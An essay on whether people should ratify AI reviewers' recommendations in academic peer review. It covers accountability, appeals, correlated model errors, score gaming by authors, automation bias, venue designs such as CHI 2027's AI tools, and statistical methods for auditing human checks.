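Accepting a paper can change a researcher's career and influences what other researchers read. Whoever makes that decision should be able to explain and correct it, and should face consequences for making it carelessly. An AI system has no job or reputation to lose, so a person must make the decision or adopt it as their own.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they support only the weaker conclusion that some person must be answerable. Programme chairs already answer for thousands of decisions they have not examined. *Let Papers Flow* counts four programme chairs for 11,603 submissions at ICLR 2025 and four for 21,575 at NeurIPS 2025. In principle, the chairs could answer for an AI system's decisions in the same way.

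When an author asks for the reasons behind a decision, a programme chair can ask the area chair, who weighed the reviews and can name the objection that settled the matter. A model can also give a fluent explanation, but nobody can be sure that it describes how the model reached its verdict. Accountability therefore needs a person who knows the case well enough to defend the outcome, and a signature alone is not enough. Conferences are finding it harder to supply such people. ICLR had 6.7 submissions per area chair in 2021 and 14.1 in 2025.

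Human review has accountability problems too. Reviewers are usually anonymous, and King and Worthington list opacity and little accountability among its known faults.

### Authors need someone to appeal to

Every review process makes mistakes, and authors are often the first to notice them, so a person must be able to reconsider and overturn the outcome. Sending the paper back to the same model is a poor substitute, since the model may repeat its misreading or change its verdict only because its scores vary from run to run.

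This argument justifies having a person at the end of the process, but not requiring that person to approve every decision. *Let Papers Flow* accepts this limited version of the argument and promises every author the same rules, the same automated first pass and the same route to a human.

However, a venue that relied on appeals to correct its AI system would learn only about wrongful rejections, because authors don't appeal when their own flawed papers are accepted. It would also hear mostly from authors with the time and confidence to complain.

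A right to reply can also burden authors. Li has seen an AI-generated review with more than 30 bullet points, and journals normally require authors to answer every point. A fair rule would let authors challenge any AI criticism but require them to answer only those the editor decides need an answer.

### One mistake, thousands of papers

When one system reviews every submission, any mistake it makes about a type of paper affects all papers of that type, whereas the varied mistakes of human reviewers partly cancel out. Baumann and colleagues conclude that replacing human bias with AI bias is not obviously an improvement.

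Suppose a good paper has an even chance of acceptance by each human committee, since a second NeurIPS committee accepted about half of the papers the first had accepted. If it is submitted to up to three venues in turn and their decisions are independent, it has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of being accepted by at least one. If all three venues rely on the same model and the model misjudges that kind of paper, all three may reject it.

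On the other hand, a repeated mistake is easier to correct, because one change can fix it for every paper, whereas nobody can retrain thousands of volunteers. But someone has to look across many papers to find it. An area chair with 14 papers may see only one affected paper, and the AI's verdict on it may look reasonable. The argument therefore supports regular venue-wide audits and more than one source of judgment at least as strongly as it supports human approval of each decision.

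### Authors can raise AI scores

Authors can raise an AI score by rewriting a paper without improving the research. If the score decided the outcome, some papers would be accepted because of their rewriting. A person who reads the paper can ask whether the results support the claims, so a person should decide.

Human judgment can also be manipulated. Baumann and colleagues mention collusion rings, in which researchers arrange to favour one another's papers, though no single trick works on every human reviewer.

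The argument works only if the person reads the paper. A chair who sees an inflated AI score and approves it passes the manipulation on. Removing the score, as AAAI does, protects against this more directly, though it does not remove every incentive to game the review. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even checks meant only to inform human reviewers lead authors to put their effort into the signals of rigour that the checks reward and to neglect better theory or exploratory work. Giving humans the final decision does little to prevent this, because authors adapt before anyone decides.

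### Importance and novelty

Whether a sound result is important depends on what a field wants to know. Researchers settle that among themselves, and no outside fact makes one answer correct, so members of the field should make the judgment, however capable the models are. Turner (2026) takes this view in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* and thinks the human role may now be to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a given journal, because that is a judgment about what a field should read.

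Two findings about AI reviewers seem to conflict. Scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms of *Nature*-family papers as more significant on average than the best human reviewer's, but judging a paper's importance was the weakest point of the AI reviews at AAAI-26.

"Significant" has two meanings in peer review. A criticism is significant if the problem it identifies matters for the paper's claims, while a paper is significant if its claims, if true, matter to the field. A reviewer can judge the first mostly from the manuscript, by working out what the main claim depends on. Judging the second requires knowing what specialists already believe, what they have tried, and which answers would change their work, much of which is never published. An AI reviewer could correctly object that a drug trial lacks a proper control group without knowing that clinicians lost interest in that kind of drug years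 ago.

Part of this judgment is factual, such as whether somebody has already published the idea, and AI systems are useful for checking that. *ReviewerToo* (2025), which tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, lists covering the literature among AI's strengths and assessing new methods and theoretical contributions among its weaknesses. An editor can let a model search for earlier work and still ask a specialist whether the submission's differences from that work matter.

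Current practice also falls short of the claim that a field judges importance for itself. The paired NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on very few of the best papers, so the "field's judgment" was largely the taste of a few people. But that taste varies between committees, whereas a venue that let one model judge importance would apply the same preferences to every paper, although nobody in the field had chosen them. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that a company's choices and the people who rate its model's answers shape what the model values.

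### Reviewers who stop judging

People learn to review by reviewing. Verma notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this work. If AI systems take over their judgments, fewer of them will learn to assess papers, and venues will eventually lack people able to check the AI or hear appeals. So people should keep making these judgments.

The mechanism is plausible but remains a prediction, because the studies of AI in peer review measured the quality of reviews and did not track how reviewers' skills changed over several years. The argument also supports practice in reviewing more than ratification, since someone who approves AI recommendations all day gets little practice in forming an independent opinion. A venue worried about lost skill would do better to have people review some papers without AI.

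The argument is a particular problem for proposals that leave only hard cases to people. *Let Papers Flow* proposes a smaller, permanent pool of specialists to review the difficult papers, but specialists learn what is normal from ordinary papers. The proposal would need another way to train them.

### Baumann and colleagues' two conditions

Baumann and colleagues turn some of these concerns into a test. They set two conditions that any automation of peer review must satisfy:

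- **Diversity of views.** The system must not collapse the range of expert feedback that peer review brings together.
- **Resistance to gaming.** Authors must not be able to raise scores by trivial changes that leave the science no better.

They argue that current AI reviewers fail both, because their reviews are too similar and a single automatic rewrite raises the scores they give. They conclude that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews.

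The conditions make more sense for a whole review process than for a model. A panel of three AI reviewers loses much of the variety of a human panel, but in Kim and colleagues' simulation, a panel of two humans and one AI reviewer kept it. A score that can be gamed does far less harm if the chair never sees it. Adding an AI report to several human reviews, as at AAAI, could therefore meet the first condition and come close to the second, even though the model would fail both on its own. The evidence is stronger for keeping AI systems from replacing a panel than for keeping them from writing any review. In their reply to critics, Baumann and colleagues take a narrower position than their headline suggests. They do not want a ban, but they object to AI taking over judgments that affect acceptance before anyone has evaluated it properly.

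In their view, even a system that met both conditions would not be ready to take over. The research community would still have to decide who is accountable when a review fails, how to check that automation improves outcomes, and how much oversight to give up for speed. They also argue that peer review is one of the ways researchers collectively steer their field, so conference organisers should not transfer that power on their own initiative.

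They would require any venue that uses a tool at scale to try to manipulate it before deploying it, show that its false alarm rate is acceptable, and publish its prompts, model versions and role in the process. They cite false alarm rates as high as 35% for current error-detection tools. In their view, AI is better suited to tasks whose results a person can quickly verify, such as spotting references that do not exist. They praise the current trial at EMNLP 2026, in which AI reviews play no part in the decision and are shown only to authors, after the period for replying to reviewers has ended.

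### Objection: human decisions are noisy and biased

If a second committee would reject about half of what the first accepted, a human decision seems an odd safeguard. Human reviewers also favour familiar methods and prestigious institutions. An editor who insists on a human decision may be adding noise to an AI reviewer's more consistent recommendation.

Consistency has limited value when the verdicts may be consistently wrong. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody has a correct measure of paper quality, so nobody can show that AI judgments are less biased rather than just more uniformly biased.

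That reply also weakens the case for human decisions, because without a correct measure nobody can show that they are better. The usual substitute is to test how well humans and models predict the venue's decisions, and the gap can be small. In *ReviewerToo*, the model's accept-or-reject verdicts matched the venue's decision 81.8% of the time, against 83.9% for the average human reviewer. This comparison favours the humans, because their reviews influenced those decisions. The claim that people decide more accurately is therefore a weak basis for human authority, but the arguments from accountability and appeal do not depend on it.

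### Objection: AI reviews are already better than experts' reviews

King and Worthington's experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed well-paid experts, is the strongest evidence for giving AI a larger role. In a later check, GPT-5.5 judged the reviews with the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). Former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. An audit classed 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims as incorrect (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%) (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026).

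King and Worthington discuss what journals might do, and in the version Turner describes, a journal publishes an official review prompt. Authors run it on their drafts as often as they like, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining questions or disagreements. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review from a prompt the journal keeps private, calls in human reviewers for hard cases, and makes the decision.

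Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reads the paper as essentially an argument for letting language models do all the reviewing. The workflow is less radical, because the editor still makes the decision, but it does remove human reviewers from most papers and leaves the editor as the only person who judges them. It also has to specify who decides which cases are hard, because if the AI reviewers do, they also choose which papers get human scrutiny.

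Under the proposal, authors would fix many problems before submission, and the letter would let them reply at the outset. The private prompt would partly protect against authors who polish a paper until it does well under the official prompt. However, if both prompts run on the same model, a paper with features that the model generally rates highly will probably do well under both. King and Worthington also worry that wide use of AI could narrow research perspectives and concentrate influence among a few providers.

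Better feedback for authors is not evidence of better publication decisions. King and Worthington did not test editorial decisions, and the service that supplied their human reviews tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a given standard. An excellent review may contain twenty good suggestions for a paper that has nothing new to say. A one-page review that explains why the central result cannot be true may be poor advice on revision but exactly what an editor needs. A fair test would give some editors AI reviews and others human reviews of the same submissions, then compare their decisions with those of a well-resourced expert panel.

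The result may also not apply to every field. King and Worthington say their sample includes purely qualitative studies, while Erz cites critics who found almost only quantitative studies in it. King and Worthington want more evidence before anyone applies the findings beyond the service and the social sciences.

Within those limits, the study weakens the case for a common division of labour, in which AI handles quality control and people judge novelty and feasibility. Turner and two colleagues had earlier argued for this division, but Turner now thinks it may be too conservative for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper. An editor can accept that and still have a person decide what the journal publishes.

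### Objection: a person who approves everything adds nothing

If an area chair adopts every AI recommendation, the outcomes are the same as under full automation but arrive later. The chair's name also gives authors the false impression that a person has considered their case.

A simple calculation, which is this author's own, shows when a human check improves accuracy. Suppose the AI system's recommendation is wrong for a share *e* of papers. The person overturns a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. The check reduces the total number of errors only if

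*e·c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

With *e* = 10% and *c* = 50%, the person must overturn fewer than 5.6% of the correct recommendations to improve accuracy. If the AI system improves until *e* = 2%, the limit falls to 1%. So as the AI improves, the check must be more precise to be justified by accuracy alone. A person who never overturns anything has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0, and so has no effect on accuracy.

The best reply is that the objection applies to ratification done badly. The rule requires a person to examine the recommendation, so a chair who approves everything unread has broken it. Ratification also has purposes that the formula leaves out, because a chair who examined the case and agreed with the AI can explain the decision and hear an appeal. A chair who didn't examine it can do neither, so a venue gains nothing from the signature itself, which is the valid part of the objection.

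### Objection: reviewers already delegate in secret

More than half of the researchers in a survey cited by Verma said they had used AI tools while reviewing. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the journal article behind the UC Davis proposal, calls this "shadow AI" and notes that journals can hardly observe or measure it. On this view, humans already have less authority over reviews than they appear to, and an official AI reviewer would at least be visible and testable.

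The Google paper warns that reviewers who hide their use of AI may defend its mistakes when authors reply, to protect their professional standing. Li expects bans on AI use to fail, because a reviewer caught by a detector can always claim to have used AI only for polishing.

But an official AI report doesn't stop anyone from privately delegating their work to AI, and if area chairs also ask a model what to do, "human ratification" may consist of one AI system approving another's recommendation. A human name is therefore poor evidence of human judgment, and the objection is a reason to ask reviewers and chairs for better evidence.

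PREreview has found reviewers who apparently used AI to write reviews without declaring it, and others who declared it properly but published several reviews very quickly. It wants a policy that makes AI use clear without being punitive. Li would let editors discard a review that they strongly suspect is entirely AI-generated, which spares authors from answering it. This could be unfair to an innocent reviewer, but it harms the reviewer less than a penalty would, and the editor can commission another review.

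### Letting machines make the first pass

*Let Papers Flow* offers the most developed alternative to human ratification. It argues that AI tools will keep increasing the number of submissions, and that conferences cannot keep expanding their committees to match. Reviewer numbers have grown, but chairs who can weigh evidence and settle disputes are much harder to find. It rejects caps on submissions because they would discourage replications and negative results.

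An automated system would examine every paper first. It would check the paper against the conference's rules, extract the main claims, look for missing comparisons, run the code where possible, and group closely related submissions. It would then produce a report with notes on uncertainty and a recommendation on whether a person should look further. People would review the uncertain, disputed or high-impact papers, hear appeals, set policy, and choose the talks and awards.

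The proposal defines fairness as applying the same rules to every paper, and it does not promise each paper equal human time. Its reason is that equal time lets a well-funded laboratory capture reviewers' attention by submitting many variations on one idea.

*Let Papers Flow* rejects an AI judge that issues final verdicts and says that people remain accountable. But it applies human sign-off to escalated decisions, while "low-risk" work enters a certified record quickly. If nobody examines a low-risk paper before it enters that record, the AI has in effect accepted it. This policy is defensible, but it differs from human ratification, and a conference that adopts it should say so.

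#### When it would save effort

The proposal includes a formula for deciding whether the system is worthwhile. Let *h*₀ be the human hours that an ordinary paper takes now, *h* the hours for an escalated paper, *w* the value of an hour, *c* the computing cost per paper, *p* the share of papers escalated, and *F* the average cost per paper of the machine's mistakes. Human review costs *h*₀·*w* per paper, and the new system costs *c* + *p·h·w* + *F*. The new system is cheaper if

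*p* < *h*₀/*h* − (*c* + *F*)/(*h·w*)

As an invented example, suppose an ordinary paper takes 12 hours, an escalated one takes 20, an hour is worth $50 and computing costs $1 per paper. Suppose also that 5% of submissions contain a serious error, and each error the machine misses costs the field $5,000. For a machine that misses 39.5% of these errors, *F* = 0.05 × 0.395 × 5,000, or about $99, and the system saves money if it escalates fewer than 50% of papers. For one that misses 83%, *F* is about $208 and the limit falls to 39%. If each missed error costs $15,000 instead, the limit is 30% for the first machine, and the second cannot save money at any escalation rate.

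These two miss rates come from *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026). Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

The formula is biased against the machine in one respect, because it counts the machine's mistakes but not those of human reviewers. It should count only the mistakes the machine makes beyond those people would make. If people would miss just as many errors, *F* drops out of the comparison. Applying the formula properly therefore requires testing people and machines on the same flawed papers. How much harm a published error does is also a value judgment, so conferences with identical data could reasonably reach different answers.

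#### Which cases are clear

The proposal also depends on a stable way to tell clear cases from hard ones. Hamroun had the same four models review the 200 unaltered articles. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of the articles received a recommendation of major revision or rejection. A rule that sent every such paper to a human would escalate 35 papers with one model and all 200 with another. Some of these verdicts may be justified, since published articles can still deserve major criticism, but the models can't all be right.

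Verma found the opposite tendency in older models. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from ACL 2017, and four of the models accepted nearly all of them. o3 and GPT-5 accepted almost two-thirds, while the conference had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. ACL may have accepted a larger share of those 137 papers, which would be the proper comparison. Still, as Guo's comparisons of model versions also suggest, using a different model would change which cases count as clear and which as hard.

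*Let Papers Flow* avoids some of this trouble by asking the machine bounded questions, such as whether the code runs, instead of for an overall verdict. It also proposes to start with feedback to authors and simple checks, and to route papers only later. The early stages need much less trust in the machine than the later ones, in which low-risk papers enter the record without human judgment.

### What better models would change

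Better models would weaken the arguments that rest on today's error rates. If cosmetic rewriting comes to have less effect on models' scores, the case against using those scores becomes weaker, although authors will have better rewriting tools too. Models may also get better at recognising novelty, as far as that depends on knowing earlier work. As the inequality above shows, a human check on a very accurate system can easily lower overall accuracy.

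Even if AI reviewers made fewer errors, someone would still need to answer for each decision, and authors would still have a claim to a hearing, though fewer would need one. The question of who should choose a field's priorities would also remain, because even a model with perfect knowledge of the literature would have to favour some research goals over others. A field could delegate that choice to a model, but the field itself would decide whether to do so and could reverse the decision.

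Two of the concerns could become more serious as AI reviewers improve. People are more likely to stop exercising their own judgment when a system is nearly always right, so human reviewers would be at greater risk of losing their skill. Repeated mistakes would become rarer but harder to notice, because fewer people would be looking for them. If most journals and conferences also used the same one or two best models, a paper of the kind those models misjudge would have few other places to go.

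## Designing the human decision so that it is a real check

Requiring people to ratify AI recommendations protects authors only if those people notice the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, makes that less likely. A venue can limit this bias by controlling what a chair sees and when, and it can measure how many wrong recommendations chairs still ratify.

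### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

The live trials at AAAI, ICLR and ICML can't answer this question for peer review, because none of them gave chairs recommendations the organisers knew were wrong. The best measurements come from other fields.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

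In experiments described in a *Management Science* article by UC Davis researchers, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) found that people often adopt wrong AI recommendations even on tasks they can do perfectly alone. One cause was discomfort at contradicting an algorithm that an institution had endorsed, and a journal's official AI review has that kind of endorsement. People conformed less when they thought their decision had serious consequences. This may help in peer review, but nobody has tested it there.

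*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems than today's, but the pattern suggests that a chair's check adds most on questions the chair understands better than the model does.

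Frequent agreement with a machine does not prove automation bias. Spanish police use the VioGén system to score the risk of repeated domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* In a brief on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) accepts that the officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, but questions how much independent judgment remains. The EDPS also rejects common assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgment and that the person overseeing a system has the authority to decide.

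### A procedure for ratification

The procedure described here combines safeguards from several venues and proposals. No venue has tested all of it together.

The chair first reads the paper and any human reviews, then records a provisional outcome, the main reason for it and a level of confidence. The reviewing site locks this entry before it shows the AI report. The chair can then compare the report with their own position, and the venue gets a record of how often chairs changed their minds and in which direction. The AAAI-26 organisers had only survey answers on this. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, make a related case for tools that support a person's own reasoning rather than hand over a finished answer.

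If recording a view takes ten minutes, 1,500 cases would take 250 hours. A venue could require this step only for papers the system suggests rejecting, but the chair would then know the system's suggestion from the request. Including some papers that the system does not suggest rejecting avoids this.

The chair then opens the AI report, in which every criticism points to a page, an equation or a quoted passage. The UC Davis researchers want short flags first, with evidence that the reader can expand, and no advice to accept or reject. If a venue lets its system suggest an outcome, the suggestion should come after the evidence. For any criticism that something is missing, the report should list the sections and supplementary files the system searched, because false criticisms are often of this kind. The chair marks each criticism that could affect the outcome as confirmed, refuted or unresolved,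 after checking that any quotation is accurate and supports the criticism.

Some cases should always go to a second person.

| What triggers escalation | Who takes the case | What that person settles |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI reviewers disagree sharply over something that affects the decision | A specialist in the paper's topic | Whether the criticism behind the disagreement is right |
| A possible ethics problem, or a clue to the authors' identity | The ethics or programme chairs | Whether review can continue, and with which reviewers |
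| Any AI suggestion to reject early | A second chair who has not seen the first chair's verdict | Whether the paper should go to full review |
| A chair adopts the AI's view without citing new evidence | A senior area chair | Whether the change has a good reason |

The venue should escalate only a small share of papers. If it escalates half of them, the second person will have no more time for each than the first did.

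Next, the chair writes the reasons for the decision in their own words, citing specific parts of the paper. To keep these reasons comparable, organisers could also use fixed grounds, as CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, did for its early rejections in 2026. It used four: a contribution too small for the paper's length, or a grossly insufficient literature review, data, or detail about the method. Fixed grounds let organisers compare rejections between chairs and research areas, and reasons in the chair's own words give the author something specific to answer.

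Authors can then contest the decision in a short reply that identifies a factual mistake in it, and someone who took no part in the decision reads the reply. These limits on replies keep the process manageable. Finally, the venue audits a random sample of uncontested cases, including both rejected papers and papers that went on to full review. The auditors should judge each paper without seeing the AI report or the outcome.

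### What CHI 2027 allows its tools to do

CHI 2027 is the most detailed public example of a venue working out these rules. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that no AI system decides whether to accept or reject a paper. They argue that saying there is a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that human involvement is a safeguard only if it is clear what a system produces, who sees the output, what those people should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it.

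Grootjen and Matviienko (2026), in *Insights Into the Program Committee*, count 642 associate chairs, 57 subcommunity chairs and six Paper Chairs. Associate chairs do the work of area chairs, each subcommunity chair oversees a group of associate chairs, and the Paper Chairs run the whole process. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes what the tools produce.

| Tool | What it produces | What people decide |
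|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | A list of missing information, such as reviewers' identification numbers | Authors correct the problems within a short period |
| Reviewer matching | Three suggested reviewers for each paper | The associate chair accepts them or picks others |
| Desk-rejection support | Flags on papers that may not qualify for review | Chairs check each flagged paper and decide whether to reject it |
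| Rubric report | An assessment of originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | CHI 2027 decided not to use it |

The first tool is the easiest to check, because an identification number is either there or not. Desk-rejection flags vary more in how easy they are to check. A chair can confirm in seconds that authors left their names in the paper, but CHI can also desk-reject a paper for being out of scope or for ignoring research on human–computer interaction. Those judgments leave more room for automation bias. An associate chair who accepts all three suggested reviewers may also be trusting the tool too much, although CHI 2027's *Finding the Right Reviewers* (2026) notes that chairs already had a tool that scored how well reviewers matched a paper.

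Cox and colleagues defend narrow tools by arguing that people and machines fail in different ways. They cite checks by the company GPTZero, which found apparently nonexistent references in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had passed. A chair can look up a suspicious reference in a minute, so this kind of flag is well suited to human confirmation.

#### The abandoned rubric report

The rubric report was the most ambitious of the four tools. A year earlier, CHI had introduced "assisted desk rejection" to remove papers before full review if they had little chance of acceptance. Under CHI 2026 (2025), several chairs decided each rejection jointly and wrote a meta-review. For 2027, the organisers planned to have an AI system assess every paper against the rubric. If the assessment suggested rejection, the associate chair would read it together with the paper and form a judgment. If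 the associate chair agreed, a subcommunity chair and a Paper Chair would have to confirm the rejection, and the authors would get written feedback.

On 27 August 2026, Crichton (2026) described the plan on social media as chairs reading AI summaries to reject 40–50% of submissions before review. Echtler (2026) asked the conference the same day to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Two days later, Cox and colleagues listed the report as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review". The conference's page on its process still described the report in early September, so an author who read only that page would have thought it was in use.

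Under the plan, an associate chair who thought the AI assessment was too harsh could send the paper to full review without anyone else's approval, but rejecting a paper required two more people to agree. This makes sense because full review can still identify a weak paper, while a paper rejected by mistake has no further chance that year.

It also had two weaknesses. The associate chair would have seen the AI assessment while reading the paper, without having first recorded their own view. The final check was also more work than the six Paper Chairs could do carefully. CHI 2026 received 6,730 complete submissions. If CHI 2027 received the same number and rejected 40% of them at this stage, each Paper Chair would have had to confirm about 450 rejections, which would take 75 hours at ten minutes each.

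CHI also cut the number of associate chairs by 42%, from 1,109 to 642, mainly by assigning one to each paper instead of two. Each subcommunity chair now oversees 11 associate chairs on average, down from 20, so associate chairs get closer supervision. Three external reviewers read each paper in full review, but there is no longer a second associate chair who might notice a mistake in how the first one handles it.

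### Four other designs

AAAI-26 put its AI reports through a self-critique, a second AI check and a human inspection before releasing them. Biswas and colleagues report that the organisers also checked for invented citations, kept logs from every stage for later audits, and reran the system on a few papers whose graphics it had not converted properly. These checks can stop a harmful or broken report, but they do little to protect an author from a well-written criticism that is wrong. The chair has to catch such errors, and the pilot didn't measure how often chairs did.

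Under the UC Davis proposal, authors receive the AI review first and write a short response without changing the paper. Human reviewers then read the paper, the AI review and the response together. Authors can refute mistaken criticisms early, but reviewers see the AI review before forming their own opinions.

The researchers' mathematical model shows why that matters. Let *ω* be the weight that reviewers give the AI review, *A* the variance of the AI's error, and *B* the variance of the error in the average of the reviewers' own assessments. The variance of the error in the estimate of the paper's quality that reaches the editor is

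*ω*²·*A* + (1 − *ω*)²·*B*

Adding reviewers reduces *B* but not the first term, because all the reviewers read the same AI review. In one of the researchers' examples, three reviewers without AI produce a variance of 0.476. If *ω* is 0.2, two reviewers who together spend the same total time and also read a rather poor AI review (*A* = 2, *B* = 0.60) produce 0.463, so the journal gets a slightly better estimate with one fewer reviewer.

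With the same values of *A* and *B*, however, the smaller panel is better only if *ω* is between about 0.15 and 0.31. At 0.5, the variance is 0.65, over a third higher than with three reviewers and no AI. So the benefit disappears if reviewers rely on the AI review moderately more than in the example. The model also assumes that the AI's errors have no consistent direction, so a system that is always too harsh would add further error.

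The researchers propose measuring reliance on the AI review by randomly withholding it from some reviewers. Comparing the two groups would also show whether the opposite problem occurs, with reviewers raising their standards because the AI keeps flagging the same issue, such as missing robustness checks. The researchers don't claim to know which effect will occur.

In **mutual supervision**, people and an AI system check each other. *Position* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this in two separate halves. In one, the AI system writes a review without a score, and several people score the paper and explain where they agree or disagree with the review. In the other, human reviewers write reviews without scores, and the AI system infers a score from each one and flags reviews that seem superficial, inaccurate or too harsh. Neither side sees the other half, and an area chair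 compares the results.

Wang and colleagues tried this on one rejected ICLR 2025 paper, which its reviewers had scored 3, 6, 6 and 8, an average of 5.75. Four new people who read a review by ChatGPT 5.1 scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5.25. From the four original reviews, the model inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8, an average of 7.0, and the area chair still rejected the paper.

The human supervisors need not be experts and may only skim the paper, and automation bias is most likely under those conditions. Two of the reviewers did consult the original paper because they worried that the AI's output was biased or shallow. The gap between the averages also shows that disagreement is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the people were too harsh or that the model was too generous. Wang and colleagues leave open how chairs should respond. They recommend starting with the half in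 which AI checks human reviews, because it leaves reviewers' work unchanged and chairs can ignore the flags. Reviewers would still need to provide their own scores, at least until someone has shown that the model can infer them.

Triage saves the most time. In *From Months to Days*, the United Nations University describes its system, in which specialised AI agents score papers. Papers clearly above or below a threshold get rapid decisions, and experts examine the borderline ones. The university wants human editors to make all final decisions, sampled results to be audited regularly, and authors who contest a decision to have access to human review.

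It is hard to make a decision both rapid and carefully checked by a human. If editors spend only moments on a "clear" rejection, a paper that the system badly misjudged gets less human attention than one it flagged as difficult. The system flags papers for human scrutiny when its models disagree, but models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that a case is clear. A safer version would use rapid decisions only to send papers forward to full review, where people can still correct a mistake.

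### Measuring whether the check works

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and an AI tool suggests early rejection for 1,500 of them, including 75 that deserve full review. A chair examines every suggestion and never overturns a correct one. Whether those 75 papers get a full review then depends on whether the chair notices the tool's mistakes.

| | Chairs catch 80% of wrong suggestions | Chairs catch 20% of wrong suggestions |
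|---|---|---|
| Suggestions overturned | 60 | 15 |
| Papers wrongly rejected | 15 | 60 |
| Agreement with the tool | 96% | 99% |

The careless chairs let through four times as many wrong rejections but agree with the tool only three percentage points more often. Their 99% agreement rate would be ideal if the tool had made only 15 mistakes. A venue therefore cannot tell from the override rate how well chairs are checking unless it also knows how often the tool is wrong.

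Requiring more people to sign off helps only if each one checks the decision independently. A second chair who also catches 20% would reduce the 60 wrong rejections to 48, and a third would reduce them to about 38. One careful chair does better than all three. If the second and third chairs trust the first, all 60 remain.

#### Inserting suggestions known to be wrong

A venue can measure the catch rate by inserting wrong suggestions on purpose. The organisers choose, for example, 100 papers that two experienced chairs have independently judged fit for full review without seeing any AI output. They add a plausible AI report suggesting rejection to each paper and mix these cases with the real ones. If chairs overturn 80 of the 100 suggestions, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. With 20 inserted cases, 16 catches would give the same estimate but a wider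 interval of about 58% to 92%.

The catch rate also helps interpret the override rate. If chairs overturned 60 real suggestions and caught 80% of the inserted mistakes, the tool probably made about 60/0.8, or 75, mistakes, and chairs missed 15 of them. If they overturned 15 and caught 20%, the estimated total is still 75, but they missed 60. This calculation assumes that the overturned suggestions were wrong and that the inserted mistakes are as hard to spot as the tool's own. Reusing real mistakes from an earlier year would make the second assumption more plausible.

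Chairs should know that the venue runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The organisers must withdraw every inserted suggestion before it can affect an author, and they should not insert too many. In this example, 100 extra cases would raise the share of wrong suggestions from 5% to 11%, and chairs who see mistakes more often may start to check more carefully than they normally would.

#### What an audit can rule out

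An audit measures the mistakes that remain after the chairs have finished. In the example, auditors who re-examined 300 randomly chosen rejections would expect to find about three wrong ones if the chairs caught 80% of the mistakes, and about twelve if they caught 20%. That difference is large enough to tell the two groups of chairs apart in most cases.

An audit that finds no mistakes may still have missed some. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no wrong ones. A clean audit of 300 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, which could mean 80 wrong decisions at a venue with 8,000 uncontested ones. In general, finding zero errors in *n* cases leaves an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

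Auditors will also disagree with some sound decisions, just as paired committees disagree with each other. If one auditor's dissent counted as a mistake, much of the measured error rate would be ordinary disagreement between people. It is better to count a rejection as wrong only when two auditors working separately would both have sent the paper to full review, or when they find that the stated reason is false.

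### Signs of an empty check

A venue can watch for some warning signs without any experiment:

- **Almost no overrides.** If chairs approve hundreds of suggestions and overturn none, either the tool made no mistakes or the chairs aren't finding them. Organisers should insert some wrong suggestions to find out which. A chair who never overturns anything when colleagues with similar papers do so is also worth a closer look.
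- **Very short decision times.** Nobody can read a paper's claims and methods in 40 seconds. The reviewing site should measure how long the chair had the paper open as well as the time between opening the case and deciding. Long times prove little, since people leave pages open while doing something else.
- **Reasons copied from the AI report.** Software can compare the two texts, though a chair who agrees with a criticism may reasonably repeat it. The stronger warning is a reason that mentions nothing in the paper beyond what the report already cited, or one that repeats the report's mistake.

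Organisers should look at workload before blaming individual chairs. If the tool flags so many papers that chairs have only five minutes per case, reminding them to be careful will not give them more time. The venue can raise the tool's threshold so that it flags fewer papers, recruit more chairs, or send papers to full review when nobody has time to examine them.
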